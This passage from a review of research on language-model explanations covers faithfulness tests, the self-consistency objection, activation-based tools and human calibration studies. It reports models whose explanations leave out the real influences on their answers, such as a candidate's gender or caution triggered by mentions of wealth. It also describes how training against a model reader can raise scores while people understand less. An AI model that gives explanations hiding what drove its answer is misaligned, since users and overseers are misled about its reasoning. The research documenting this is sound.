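Researchers can also leave out the reader and compare an explanation directly with the effects of changing the input. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) does this for models' explanations of their own answers. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time, and its explanations mentioned skills, character and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. A reader who trusted the explanations would have expected it to keep preferring the 26-year-old.

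To do this systematically, they had another model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They define a concept's causal effect as the average divergence between the answers before and after the change. For a single change it is

CE = Σ P′(y) log [P′(y) / P(y)],

where P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, P′(y) is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over the possible answers. For the swapped genders, with natural logarithms, this is

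0.70 × log(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42.

A concept with no influence has an effect of 0. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer. For gender, the EE was 0.

Faithfulness on a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. It is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that most affect the model's answer, and negative when they mostly cite those that affect it least. Each question has only a few concepts, so its correlation is unreliable on its own. Matton and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that pools evidence from all the questions.

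They applied the method to 30 questions from medical licensing exams, each describing a patient. They only removed concepts, because it is hard to say how a small change in a clinical measurement should affect an answer. Faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the order of the models is uncertain.

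One question concerned a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused fluids and meals. The models had to choose a long-term treatment. These are the figures for Claude:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

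The patient's mental status affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, but the explanations never mentioned it. Across these three concepts alone, the correlation is close to −1. The published score for the question is weaker, at −0.27 with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22, because it includes the remaining concepts and draws on other questions. A doctor who relied on the explanations would double-check the blood pressure but have no reason to recheck the note that the patient was alert and oriented.

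In a second set of 30 questions, designed to reveal social bias, the researchers found a previously unreported omission in the models' explanations. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, and explained that the descriptions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Mentioning wealth apparently made the models more cautious, perhaps because of their safety training, but their explanations did not mention this effect.

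GPT-3.5 had the highest faithfulness score on these questions, 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. But its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's, which more often left out the effect of the model's caution. An employer would probably consider unreported bias worse, so she would choose the wrong model if she relied on the score alone.

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may explain themselves better or worse. GPT-4o also made some mistakes when rewriting questions, and changing one concept at a time can give misleading results when two concepts are correlated.

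### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object to all tests that change a model's input and compare its outputs. A faithful explanation is supposed to reflect the reasoning behind an answer, but these tests check only whether the model's outputs in different cases are consistent with each other, not the reasoning that produced them. They call this property self-consistency.

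One such test adds words to the input until the answer changes, and fails the explanation if it does not mention the added words. In a simplified example, a model judges that "3! = 2x3" follows from "3! = 1x2x3". When "one times" is inserted into the first statement, the model answers that it no longer follows, and its explanation does not mention the insertion. An explanation that did mention it would pass, but a model can compute its answer in one way and produce a matching explanation in another, possibly using entirely different weights. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

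They also ran several existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. This gets somewhat closer to the model's processing, but they don't claim it measures faithfulness either.

The objection weakens a passed test much more than a failed one. GPT-3.5's preference followed the candidates' genders, but its explanations never mentioned gender, so they left out an influence on the choice, whatever was happening inside the model. If they had mentioned gender every time, the test still could not have shown that they came from the computation behind the choice. That limit matters a great deal to a researcher who studies how the model reasons, but a developer who only wants to know what the model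 will do can still use an explanation that passes, as long as the test covered the kinds of input she expects.

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, respond to the objection by comparing explanations with the model's internal representations. They extract the concepts that an explanation cites, check whether each one matters inside the model, and calculate

F = (cited concepts that matter internally) / (all cited concepts).

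How the researchers decide that a concept matters depends on the task. In one task, models have to combine two facts, for example to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. A model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film. The researchers use Patchscopes to turn the model's activations at the film's title into descriptions, and count the explanation as faithful if Bergman's name appears in any of them. When the models answered correctly, 48 per cent of explanations passed this test for the smallest Gemma-2 model, 61 per cent for the middle one and 69 per cent for the largest.

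Even when the final answer was correct, Patchscopes found the correct intermediate name only 48 to 65 per cent of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models may sometimes link the film directly to the country. Patchscopes may also have missed the name, since it performed poorly in the tests of Li and colleagues. It could also report a name that the activation doesn't contain, because the model that describes the activation may know who directed *Persona* and supply Bergman's name itself. In this task, then, the reply to the self-consistency objection depends on Patchscopes, which has its own problems of faithfulness.

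On news and legal text classification, the researchers tested each concept on a fixed list with a causal intervention: they found a direction for it in the model's activations, subtracted that direction in increasing amounts, and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. Where the models had classified correctly, average faithfulness ranged from 53 to 96 per cent, depending on the model and dataset. Bigger models were not consistently more faithful. Intervening in this way gives better evidence that a concept matters than finding its name in a description, but it works only for concepts someone has already listed and labelled.

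The formula also does not penalise omissions, because it counts only the concepts an explanation cites. An explanation that said a nurse was chosen for her skills would score 100 per cent if skills had any real effect, even if gender had a larger effect. Matton and colleagues' method would detect that omission without looking inside the model.

### Predictions from the transcript alone

Reading a model's activations could also help a reader predict the model better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, tests this on ordinary model behaviour. Each item is a claim that some feature of a prompt drives some behaviour of the model. A predictor judges whether editing that feature would change the behaviour, and the researchers can check the judgement by making the edit and running the model again.

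Bazzani and Mossing report that predictors given the output of an activation-based tool did no better than one that saw only the conversation transcript. This was true for all three tools tested, including NLAs, and for both target models. The researchers adjusted the prompts themselves and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight, but neither improved the predictions. The tools also did not help with a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

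The same kinds of tools gave auditors a clear advantage in games where they had to discover what a narrowly fine-tuned model had learned. This fits Minder and colleagues' suspicion that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces.

The tools' outputs almost always described both the feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. A judge model checked NLA explanations for claims where the edit did change the behaviour, and found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Hints of a connection were common, such as a concept appearing near the words where the behaviour began, but they were often noisy or repeated what was already in the transcript. The outputs sometimes influenced predictions, for example by revealing an association that the model had memorised.

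When a model refuses a request from someone who says he is a locksmith, an explanation of its activations might mention locksmiths, break-ins and an upcoming refusal. Even if all of this were accurate, the reader would not know whether the model would have helped a landlord with the same request, because the activations come from one run and answering that requires comparing two.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information of this kind, and they cite the transcript comparison as support. Such a lack could also explain why NLAs made so little progress on their test with the black squares. The information might still be there in a form that present tools do not put into words. Either way, someone who suspects that a particular feature matters would do better to edit the prompt and run the model again, because the result is more reliable than any prediction. Explanations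 would be more valuable for suggesting which of the many possible edits to try, and a test that supplies the claims in advance does not measure that.

### How people judge a model's answers

The readers in these experiments were language models. Fewer studies have tested people, and a famous one, in which grandmasters learned to predict some of AlphaZero's moves, had only four participants. Steyvers and colleagues tested far more people on a simpler kind of prediction. Each participant saw 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Ranking scores measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

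| Model | Ranking score of the model's confidence | Ranking score of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the two columns the discrimination gap. The models' output probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers were right, but people could learn very little of this from the explanations. The study also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's percentages were further from the models' true accuracy than the models' own were. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were too confident in the models.

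Most participants could not make up for this with their own knowledge. Those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations of multiple-choice answers then answered the questions themselves, and they were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, people were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent.

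In a second experiment, the explanations began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and they came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest contained only the statement, in about 9 words. People gave lower estimates when the wording was less certain. Longer explanations raised their trust but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their ranking score averaged 0.54 after a long explanation and 0.57 after the statement alone.

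The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, they kept only the ratings where they agreed. In this subset, the calibration gap was much smaller, though people's calibration error was still generally higher than the model's. The discrimination gap also narrowed for all three models, with strong evidence for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate evidence for PaLM 2. These improvements are simulated, since no participant used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

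Better wording helped people notice when the model was probably wrong, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. The medical researcher wants to learn something new from a model, so knowing when to doubt it would be useful but not enough.

### When the wording is the obstacle

A reader may also fail to follow an explanation because its sentences are difficult. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, an October 2026 study by Clark, Martin and Mahowald, counts features that earlier experiments linked to slower or harder reading. These include unusual word pairs, long distances between words that belong together, strings of three or more nouns, and nonliving subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "where this asymmetry bites".

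Researchers collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. All nine used more rare word sequences and more mismatched subjects and verbs than people do in comparable writing. To check whether easier wordings were available, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. Most of the features that made the text difficult became rarer, particularly in chats and coding sessions, so the content had not required them.

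Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code is partly responsible, because it rewards correct answers whether or not anyone can follow them, and limited space favours dense text. In a small test, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to turn lists of facts into sentences, and penalised longer sentences. The model became more likely to use shorter variants, for example by leaving out an optional "that", including in some constructions it had not been trained on. People usually decide by context, and are more likely to keep the "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

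This experiment shows that a length penalty can have this effect, but not that it explains the style of the large commercial models. The study had no human readers, so it did not measure how much understanding people lose. The problem can be reduced. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, although only eight of the differences were larger than the statistical uncertainty.

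### Replacing human readers with models

Language models are cheap readers, and some evidence suggests that their judgements of explanations correlate with people's. But using them removes from the measurement the very step in which a person might fail to understand the text. In the notation of usable information, let T be the explanation and Y the target model's answer to a new input. The loss that belongs to the human reader is

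I_model(T → Y) − I_person(T → Y),

where each term is the information about Y that one kind of reader can extract from T. A test with a model as the reader estimates only the first term. If a model predicts 18 of 20 answers from an explanation and a person predicts 12, the published score will be 90 per cent, and nothing in it will indicate that the person did no better than someone who always guessed "negative".

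The first term can also be too high for reasons unrelated to wording. A model reader may already be able to do the target's task, as GPT-4o-mini was when it had the names of the professions. It is also not subject to fatigue when reading long explanations, and it may not share people's tendency to trust them more, so a test with such a reader could miss the problem that Steyvers and colleagues found.

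A stronger model is not necessarily a better substitute for a human reader. Clark and colleagues point out that people remember only some of what they have just read, whereas current models have full access to very long texts. They cite findings that larger models often match human reading times less well than smaller ones do. A newer model may therefore get more from a dense explanation than an older model would, even though people get no more from it.

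The difference between human and model readers matters most when developers train a model to write explanations that suit the reader. If another model's predictions determine the reward, training doesn't discourage sentences that only a model can follow easily, and the score can rise while people understand less. The two kinds of reader can differ widely, as when Gemini read BabelTele with high accuracy but students struggled with it.

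Poché and colleagues checked their results with two Gemini models as readers and got similar rankings of the explanation methods, with non-negative matrix factorisation first each time. The ranking is therefore less likely to reflect a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. But all three readers were language models, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no proof people would rank the methods the same way.
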